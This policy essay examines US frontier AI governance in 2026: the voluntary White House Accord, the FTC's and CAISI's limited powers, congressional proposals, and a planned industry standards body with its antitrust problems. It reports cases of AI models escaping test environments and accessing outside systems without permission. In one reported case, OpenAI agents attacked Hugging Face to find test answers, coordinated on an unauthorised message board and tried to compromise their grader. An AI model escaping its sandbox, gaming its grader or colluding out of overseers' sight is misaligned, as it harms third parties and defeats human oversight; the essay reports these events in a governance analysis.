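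The order gives government testers a place to work and a routine to follow. The law firm Skadden noted in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight, as Sacks had feared. But developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule, so the order helps the government learn more about willing companies without giving it any new power over the others.

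Officials spent the summer negotiating the details with the companies. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, describes talks in July about standards for releasing advanced models. The White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August, and the meeting produced a new voluntary framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the government kept the framework's text private, which annoyed smaller labs. Their complaint seems fair, because a start-up can't prepare for a standard that only its larger competitors have read, and outsiders can't judge whether the standard is any good.

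### How the plan for a standards body stalled

Meanwhile officials were circulating a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models. It then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By early September, the White House was debating how much self-regulation to have. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes the remaining options as Hassabis's FINRA-style body and a voluntary ratings scheme like the one the Motion Picture Association runs for films.

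Zuckerberg raised concerns about the regulator in a call to Trump in the week of 17 August. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had each met Trump in recent weeks to argue against the new body, and that the plan then stalled. *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026) summarises the report in Korean. The White House was also split, with Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanting more oversight and Sacks wanting as little as possible.

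The three men argued that the body would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had the strongest models. This is Stigler's worry about regulation that protects incumbents, and it deserves a serious answer whoever raises it. But Meta and Musk's xAI compete with those three labs, and Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry, could lose sales if a board slowed development. Thomas's independent majority on the board or a government supervisor with control over the threshold could have reduced the danger, but the three executives preferred no new body at all.

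Musk's position is unclear. When Amodei warned in mid-September that development had to slow, Musk replied that "Dario is right". But TVN24's *Bez zmian. Ta trójka miała przekonać Trumpa* reports that Musk's company, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, presented no plan to slow down or to cooperate with other labs on doing so.

### What six companies promised

The replacement came together in about a week. The idea grew out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg discussed it with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that administration officials helped shape the text before Trump's lunch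 with the executives on 29 September.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and so did Trump. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also ensures that models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
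2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The language about hacking responded to real events. Infosecurity Magazine lists four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models got out of their test environments.

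If the companies follow all four layers, the Accord should improve on letting developers evaluate themselves, because an auditor who reports to directors can bypass a manager who doesn't want to hear bad news. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and that the companies need not use the same tests. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both would have kept their commitments. The auditor's findings go to the board committee. The Accord doesn't require the company to publish them or send them to the government, and it sets no penalties.

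The fourth layer also depends on who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the directors on its committee will owe their seats to him. They may still be independent in the usual legal sense, with no job at Meta and no business with it. That independence protects against ordinary conflicts of interest, but it does less to help them overrule Zuckerberg, who can replace them.

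The Accord creates six separate systems of internal control, and no signatory has to obey anyone outside its own company. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which is the closest the Accord comes to a governance board, but a company could ignore any standard it disliked. Trump called the Accord "morally binding," which is reasonable because a company has a duty to keep its public promises. He also compared it to a constitution, but a constitution sets up institutions with authority over the people it governs, and the Accord sets up no institution with authority over the companies. Trump also mentioned a possible ten-person board to police AI safety, without naming any members, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion*.

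Suppose the company with the dangerous cyber model has signed the Accord, and its auditor reports that the safeguards don't reliably stop an attack. The board committee must make sure the company fixes the problem, but the Accord doesn't require the fix before the release. The directors could decide that a patch next month is good enough. Customers and the government might never learn about the report.

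The signatories disagree about what comes next. The text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the Accord a start. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Sacks treated the work as finished.

### The task force and the December deadlines

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which reports to the president and to Wiles (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Clayton supervised FINRA as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term. The task force has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and on what responsibility the federal government should have for them.

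Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials expected the task force to treat industry as the main manager of risk. Under its charter, the task force will review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements that existing law allows. It could propose better incident reporting, but is unlikely to ask Congress for a regulator. The charter also allows the administration to extend the work or transfer it to an agency, so something more permanent could follow.

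Bessent had earlier supported oversight, but by October he was emphasizing that "the people at the labs" have to accept responsibility, according to the Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when members of the task force met the six signatories. The White House announced deadlines afterwards, CNA reports. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models' alignment. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance.

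These dates make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can, for example, ask Meta in January who its auditor is. It is a little odd that the companies are to hire auditors a month before they finish the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. During that month an auditor could push for stricter standards, or a company could choose an auditor who is happy with loose ones. The White House announced no consequence for missing a date, and the wording is softest for the committees, the part of the Accord that can overrule management.

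### What the FTC could do about a broken promise

Trump told reporters that the country would "automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that", according to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Criminal law is a poor safeguard here because it mostly applies after the harm is done. The main federal law against hacking also generally requires an intentional break-in, so a developer whose model escapes from a test by accident may not have violated it.

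The Federal Trade Commission has a more useful power. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and since 1983 the commission has used a three-part test for deception. A company's claim or omission must be likely to mislead people, those people must be acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the claim or omission must be material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. Lawyers often use this test against companies that break their own privacy policies, although no law required those companies to adopt the policies.

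The Accord could give the FTC grounds to act against a signatory. Each signatory promised to use an independent auditor, so a company that told customers it had used one when it hadn't would be making a false statement of fact. The signatories also wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which would make it harder for any of them to argue later that nobody relied on the promise.

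Vaguer commitments are harder to enforce. A company can defend almost any system as "robust internal controls", and one that "will aim" to hold a meeting by a certain date hasn't broken its word if it misses the date. Lawyers who notice this will advise their clients to promise less. Microsoft and Amazon made no promise under the Accord, so the FTC would have to find another statement of theirs to enforce.

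The penalties may also come late. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It first obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating that settlement. Seven years is a long delay in a field that changes as fast as frontier AI. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the commission's most common way of recovering money for consumers in court.

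Even a quick and aggressive FTC could only hold a company to what it says about itself. It couldn't use a deception case to set a minimum safety standard for the whole industry. A developer could avoid liability by announcing that it had dropped a commitment, as long as it did so before misleading anyone. Deception law is therefore most useful as support for a board that already has good rules. If a company advertised that it followed the board's rules and then secretly broke them, the FTC could act without a new statute.

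Acting against a signatory would also be politically difficult for the commission. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to leave risk management mainly to industry. If a signatory broke the Accord, Ferguson would have to decide whether to act over a pledge that the president signed and has praised.

### What CAISI can test and what it can't compel

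CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and got its current name and a new mission in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and voluntary standards, and it relies on that agency's general powers. Congress never passed a statute to create it, so a commerce secretary can reorganise it, as one did in 2025.

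It began with very little money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, while Britain had started its equivalent with £100 million. Federal salary limits make the problem worse.

CAISI has still done useful work. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to their models before and after release, and that year it tested models from both companies jointly with its British counterpart. In 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that agents built on them were far more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks than agents built on American models. It could do this without DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download those models, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

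It can't require a company to hand over a model, wait for test results, answer questions or fix what the tests find. It may not be the government's main tester either. The Washington Post reported in May that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were fighting over who should evaluate models, and the June order gives the classified benchmarks to the NSA. The NSA has more money and better access to secrets, but as a spy agency it can't easily explain its verdicts in public, and it may prefer to keep a newly discovered software flaw for its own use. A civilian body would earn trust abroad more easily.

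### What Congress could add

In June, OpenAI published a plan to strengthen CAISI. Congress would make it permanent, fund it properly and let it pay competitive salaries. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before release. They would also have to hire an independent auditor every year, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with enforceable consequences for companies that didn't comply. The federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

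CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it missed a deadline set by Congress, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Even a well-run agency could miss deadlines if several labs released models in the same month, and a president who wanted to weaken the system could leave posts empty. In either case, the public would bear the risk of the delay.

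The institute's stronger objection is that Congress can abolish state laws in a day, but there are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control or AI that improves itself. If Congress abolished the state laws first, developers might face no working rules for years. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement was operating.

The institute also worries about the blueprint's plan for CAISI to develop its tests with the companies it would evaluate. CAISI needs their technical knowledge, but an agency that keeps revising its standards is constantly open to influence by the most capable company it works with. The institute thinks public consultation and stated reasons for each change would help protect CAISI from that influence.

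Four months before signing the Accord, OpenAI said in its blueprint that the world needed "more than voluntary commitments". A company can consistently accept a weak arrangement while asking for a better one, but the Accord falls well short of what at least one signatory had already said it would accept.

In the same week in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it would create a federal framework and temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. Because the preemption would be temporary, Congress would at least have to return to the subject. Other bipartisan proposals go further than OpenAI's. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says they include compulsory audits, evaluations before release and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems.

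None of these proposals had become law by late November, after the midterm elections. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. The White House is unlikely to push the new Congress to create a regulator. Its own legislative proposal would preempt state laws without creating any new regulatory body, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

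Congress would also struggle to protect a new agency from the president. In 1935 the Supreme Court let Congress shield FTC commissioners from dismissal without a good reason, but *Trump v. Slaughter* ended that protection, and a new AI commission would probably be no better protected. CAISI's director already works for a member of the cabinet. If the director reported directly to the commerce secretary, as OpenAI suggests, CAISI would gain influence but become more exposed to political pressure.

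Congress could also require the agency to publish its test results and the reasons for its decisions, so that a president who wanted to favour a company would have to do so openly. It could fund the agency for several years at a time and let outsiders sue when the agency ignored its own rules. These measures wouldn't stop a president from firing a director who blocked a friend's model, but they would make the reason harder to hide.

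### Is Washington captured?

A regulated company drafted the main federal safety commitment, its competitors signed it, and the president dropped a stronger plan after private meetings with three executives. People understandably call this capture, but Carpenter and Moss's definition also requires evidence of the industry's intent and of its effect on policy.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry gains influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. The study is somewhat dated, and it records what experts believed,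 so it can't establish that any particular decision was captured. But the Accord is a clear example of agenda-setting. By circulating a draft, Zuckerberg made company-run controls the starting point for discussion, and a shared regulator was no longer being considered.

AI companies, their executives and their investors spend heavily on lobbying and elections. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, while OpenAI spent less than $2 million and Anthropic under $1 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also backed Leading the Future, a network of political committees that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public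 First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safety rules.

This money is hard to match to results, and it clearly didn't get the industry's leaders everything they asked for. OpenAI's lobbyist broadly supported the May order, but Trump cancelled it despite the Brockmans' donation. The White House also didn't create a new oversight body, though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have some of the strongest models in the world, were open to one. Donations may have helped the companies that opposed a new body, or bought access that was useful on other questions.

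Officials' careers raise a similar problem. Sacks is a venture capitalist who remains an outside participant in the Super Intelligence Force. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the government. Such people may bring the industry's assumptions with them even if nobody lobbies them. They may also have joined this administration because they already agreed with it. Industry ties don't always help a candidate, though. One man lost the top job at CAISI because of his past work for Anthropic.

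Trump's own convictions explain much of the record. He repealed Joe Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office in 2025, long before the calls of 2026. His stated reason has consistently been that rules might make America lose its lead over China. Even if he is wrong about this, or the June order would hardly have slowed anyone down, it doesn't follow that the companies gave him the idea. Lack of capacity also explains part of the record, because CAISI wasn't ready in 2026 to examine every frontier model on a deadline, with or without lobbying.

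The evidence for capture is weakest for the cancelled order in May. Musk and Meta deny that they influenced the decision, and Trump signed a similar order 12 days later. The access period did fall from 90 days to 30, closer to the 14 that some companies wanted, but that could be an ordinary compromise.

The evidence is stronger for the standards body. The chief of staff and the treasury secretary favoured more oversight, officials had a draft, and the plan stopped after three executives lobbied the president against it. The executives certainly intended that result, but it is less clear whether they caused it, since Sacks was making similar arguments inside the White House and Trump was already inclined to agree. The Accord's text is the clearest case of industry influence, because several people familiar with its drafting named Zuckerberg as its main architect.

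Even so, it is misleading to call the winning side "the industry", because companies lobbied both for and against the standards body. Each side could accuse the other of capture. If Trump had created the body, critics would have said that three leading labs had acquired a regulator to keep out competitors, but since he didn't, critics can say that the labs' rivals kept regulation weak. Which charge is right depends on what the public interest required. There is no statute to consult on that, and opinion polls give only a partial answer. In a September Reuters/Ipsos survey, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. That suggests the public wanted more than the companies were offering, but it doesn't show that people wanted a board like FINRA.

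On balance, a few companies had a great deal of influence over two important decisions, but the wider charge that they control federal AI policy remains unproven. The task force's report could change this assessment. If the new auditors find serious failures, and the task force ignores that evidence and repeats the companies' arguments in recommending that everything be left to them, its report would support the charge much more strongly than anything that happened in 2026.

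## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI: a board founded by the companies

Five days before six companies signed the White House Accord, The Information reported that three of them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were planning their own board, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had first wanted a body under federal oversight, but the White House's draft order for one had stalled. As of early December the companies had not announced a launch, and most of what outsiders know about SAFA comes from unnamed people who talked to reporters in September.

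### What SAFA would do

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The fullest account of the plan is 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also work out what each lab must do to keep the safety promises it has made.

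That last task could matter a lot. If a shared standard defined the vague words in a lab's promise, such as "robust", an auditor could check whether the lab had kept it, and the FTC would have a better chance of proving deception if the lab lied about keeping it.

The founders want well-known people in charge. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that they approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, about becoming chief executive. They also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden. 李 adds Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg, though the companies had not yet contacted everyone on their list. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises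 CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

Krishnan and Prabhakar would give SAFA allies in both parties. Christiano's position with the foundation that controls OpenAI is harder to reconcile with independence. An adviser doesn't vote on a company's case, and most people with this expertise have ties to a lab. But SAFA will need a rule like FINRA's against business ties for anyone who does vote.

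The working group had not decided on membership or whether SAFA would test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add to its tests, but they had not agreed how to divide the work. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the plan's enforcement powers remain unclear. It is also unclear who would pay for SAFA and who could overrule it.

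### What the Frontier Model Forum lacked

The three founders already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes technical papers on testing for dangerous capabilities and has set up a fund for outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

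All this helps companies that want to be careful, but the Forum doesn't examine its members' models and has no penalty for a member that ignores its advice. The founders want SAFA to be stronger and perhaps to take part in tests directly. Starting a new body also means they don't have to persuade Meta, which belongs to the Forum but rejects shared oversight of the industry. That probably makes SAFA easier to launch, but it also leaves out a major developer.

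An accident in July 2026 made the work more urgent. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws, with their usual safeguards switched off. About 1,200 agents escaped from the test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* explains that they expected to find some of the test's answers there. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. OpenAI paused part of its training and slowed other development.

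In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if this had happened to it. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar motives could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that the essay doesn't explain how he got from a test without safeguards to that forecast. The objection is fair, but the case for a board doesn't depend on the forecast. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and common rules for isolating such tests would have protected it.

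### Authority by contract

SAFA's authority would come from its members' consent. Each company would sign an agreement, perhaps promising to admit certified auditors and to report serious incidents within a few days. If a company broke the agreement, SAFA could sue it, as any party to a contract can.

According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models would stay out of the first round of evaluations but could come under SAFA's standards once their models reached a certain capability level. SAFA cannot hold them to its standards without their consent. It could download an open model and publish a critical report on it, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models, but the developer would have no duty to respond.

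Members could also leave. The agreement could make them give six months' notice or forfeit a deposit, but American courts won't enforce a payment that is meant to punish a breach rather than compensate for the loss. Most of the loss from a broken safety promise would fall on people outside SAFA, so a fair sum would be hard to set.

Suppose the company with the dangerous cyber model belongs to SAFA, and a certified auditor confirms that the model's safeguards don't reliably stop an attack. Nothing in the reported plan would let SAFA delay the release. If the members had agreed to a veto, SAFA could ask a judge for an emergency injunction. Without an injunction, customers might use the model for months before the court decided the case.

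### What could make leaving costly

Private rules can be very effective when companies can't do business without whoever enforces them. In 2006 five payment card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded a council that writes security standards for handling card data and qualifies the assessors who check compliance. The card companies enforce the standards through their contracts with banks, which pass the requirements and any fines on to shops. A shop that refuses risks losing the ability to take cards.

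Cloud providers come closest to having that kind of power over AI labs, because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. They could refuse to serve a lab that left SAFA. None has publicly promised to, and several have reasons not to. Google rents computing power to Anthropic, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested billions in labs that are also their customers. A refusal would also have less effect on a lab with its own data centres, such as Meta or xAI.

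Insurers could charge more to cover a lab that had left, or refuse to cover it. They have done this in other industries, and insurers' money helped build Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since the 1890s. But many insurers are now trying to avoid AI risks altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A large lab may also decide to bear its own losses.

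Large customers already ask software suppliers for security certificates, so they could easily ask for one from SAFA too. But that certificate doesn't exist yet, and a bank that depends on the best available coding model may not switch just because the model's developer has resigned from a standards body. The federal government is the most promising customer, since one purchasing rule could cover many departments.

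Investors have some influence now. Anthropic has just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about safety. If they are unhappy for other reasons, they can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders at Alphabet or Zuckerberg at Meta.

Publicity is the only one of these pressures that clearly works today, partly because it affects recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few had done so, Amodei writes, the other companies became much more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source on Anthropic's influence, but the mechanism is plausible in a field where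 a few hundred researchers are very hard to replace. Publicity would put pressure on a lab that left SAFA in protest against a reasonable rule, but less on a lab that stayed and quietly found a lenient auditor.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

SAFA's members would create a legal problem if they used any of these pressures jointly. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers tried to stop design copying by refusing to sell to shops that stocked copies. It investigated shops and ran its own tribunals. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the guild, calling it an "extra-governmental agency" that had taken on the work of the legislature. The Court also held that the guild could not justify the boycott by calling the copying wrongful. A lab could make a similar complaint if SAFA's members jointly cut it off for refusing to join.

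Delaying products raises a more basic difficulty, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or limiting output, as illegal "per se", without asking whether the agreement also did some good. For most other agreements they use the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Executives can go to prison for the clearest violations, and injured customers or rivals can sue for three times their losses.

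If three labs agreed to release nothing new before June, they would be limiting output. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement this way, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to succeed. The Supreme Court's 1978 decision on the National Society of Professional Engineers suggests that such a justification could fail even under the rule of reason. The society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

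Both the wording and the substance of the agreement matter. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down together with the much safer promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques as safer subjects for collaboration than release dates, training budgets and the pace of innovation.

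Most of SAFA's planned work is therefore fairly safe. It can publish a cyber test and certify people to run it, as long as each company decides for itself what to do if a model fails. A binding rule that members must hold back any model that fails would be a harder case because it would restrict output. But it would also resemble an ordinary product standard, so a court would probably weigh its benefits under the rule of reason. A flat cap on training compute would be riskier still, since it would slow every member's research, including work on models that posed no particular danger.

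Joint safety work also gives reason for suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting it. AI labs could likewise agree on a weak standard so that none of them had to spend more on safety than the others.

### What the law already allows

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In 2000 the department cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to exchange information about cyber-threats. A letter reduces the legal risk considerably, but it doesn't stop a private company or a state from suing, and the department can change its mind.

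In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber-threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, said in September that officials were considering an update to cover AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that no lab had asked to meet him by then, although he was willing to meet any that did.

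Congress has also passed laws that protect some joint work. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research. If the participants notify the government in time, a successful plaintiff can generally recover only actual losses instead of triple damages. But the act doesn't protect agreements about selling the participants' own products, and it mostly excludes limits on research they do outside the venture, so it wouldn't protect a joint slowdown.

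A 2004 amendment extended similar protection to standards bodies. To qualify, a body has to be open, balance the interests involved, and give people a fair hearing and an appeal. SAFA would have trouble meeting those conditions if three labs controlled it, so its founders would have a good reason to admit competitors, customers and developers of open models. The protection covers only the body itself, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages for what they did through it.

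Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. That seems right for nearly everything on SAFA's list. But Miller's four paths don't clearly permit the step that worries Amodei most, a joint slowdown by all the leading labs.

### The waiver and Ferguson's answer

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Next, frontier companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

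The second step might break antitrust law. A footnote says that some coordination would need government mediation or waivers. Elsewhere Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. That wording is a little confusing, because conversations about safety are already the easiest part to do legally. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said the three companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. They would need one to agree on a limit. Regulators can promise not to sue, but they can't waive the Sherman Act, and only Congress can stop everyone else from suing under it.

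Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded three days after the essay appeared, giving what he said was a personal opinion and not naming Anthropic. He said that if companies asked Washington for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off", because the regulation would keep out newcomers while the exemption let the established companies cooperate. He also compared the combination to digging a moat. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's narrow waiver.

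Democratic officials have been sceptical too. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said labs don't need to coordinate to make safe products. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

Kanter is right that a lab can make its own model safer without anyone's permission. Anthropic has since delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, with no agreement from its competitors. But Amodei's concern is that a careful lab may lose its lead to a careless one, and after a few such delays the careful lab may no longer be at the frontier. Each lab might be willing to wait if it knew that the others were waiting. Ferguson doesn't address that possibility in his reply, though he has good reason to reject a broad exemption with no public body in charge of it.

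Legislation would avoid much of the difficulty, because a company that slows down to comply with a statute hasn't made a deal with its rivals. Amodei's November sequel proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. According to Hot Air, which is otherwise hostile to the plan, the law would let the government block internal training as well as release.

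### The cartel charge

Several critics say the labs' real aim is to protect themselves from competition. The American Conservative calls Amodei's plan a cartel that would burden new companies and developers of open models. Il Foglio describes a subtler strategy, in which Anthropic adopts a costly rule and then asks governments to impose it on rivals that may find it harder to afford. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to rules "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies" under the protection of an antitrust waiver.

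A cartel usually limits supply to raise prices, and its members are tempted to cheat. Embedded evaluators would make cheating on a slowdown easier to detect, so they would help a cartel as much as a sincere safety agreement. That is a good reason to keep any joint slowdown under public control. It is a weak argument against SAFA as reported, since none of its four tasks is to limit output.

The reported membership plan also counts against the charge that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to raise their rivals' costs. If they did, they would presumably start with Meta and the open developers, but the first evaluations would leave most of those out and put the cost on the founders. This could change if Congress or a large customer made the standards compulsory, because competitors would then have to pass a test written by the three founders before they could sell.

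Even a standard written in good faith could shut out open models. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for suspicious requests and withdraw the model after an incident, but a developer that has published its weights can't reliably do either. If SAFA made monitoring a condition of approval, every open model would fail, however limited its capabilities. A fairer standard would limit how much harm a model could do and let developers meet that limit in different ways.

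Companies have used standards bodies to shut out competitors before. In the early 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. The vote mattered because many governments adopted the code as law. In 1988 the Supreme Court let the plastic conduit's maker sue over it. Such a lawsuit can compensate a competitor years later, but SAFA could prevent much of the harm by giving open developers seats and a right of appeal from the beginning.

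The choice of auditors needs similar care. The American Conservative points out that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. Neither arrangement proves that the evaluators are biased, but Accenture has a financial incentive to please Anthropic. SAFA could reduce this problem by collecting fees from all its members and assigning the auditors itself. If METR's founder became SAFA's scientific adviser, she would have to stay out of any decision about certifying METR.

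### Would a private board delay the law?

Another objection is that SAFA could make legislation less likely. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the bank supervisors Amodei takes as a model are effective because serious government penalties back them, and that without such penalties the industry can't be expected to restrain itself. Senator Bernie Sanders wants much stricter rules than SAFA could make. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*.

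The founders seem to want a law. Amodei has repeatedly asked for one, and Lehane called for compulsory national safety rules six days before OpenAI confirmed the talks on a standards body. But a private board could delay legislation even if its founders want it. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more, 李 reports. If they succeed, officials may decide that the problem is solved. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up another institution.

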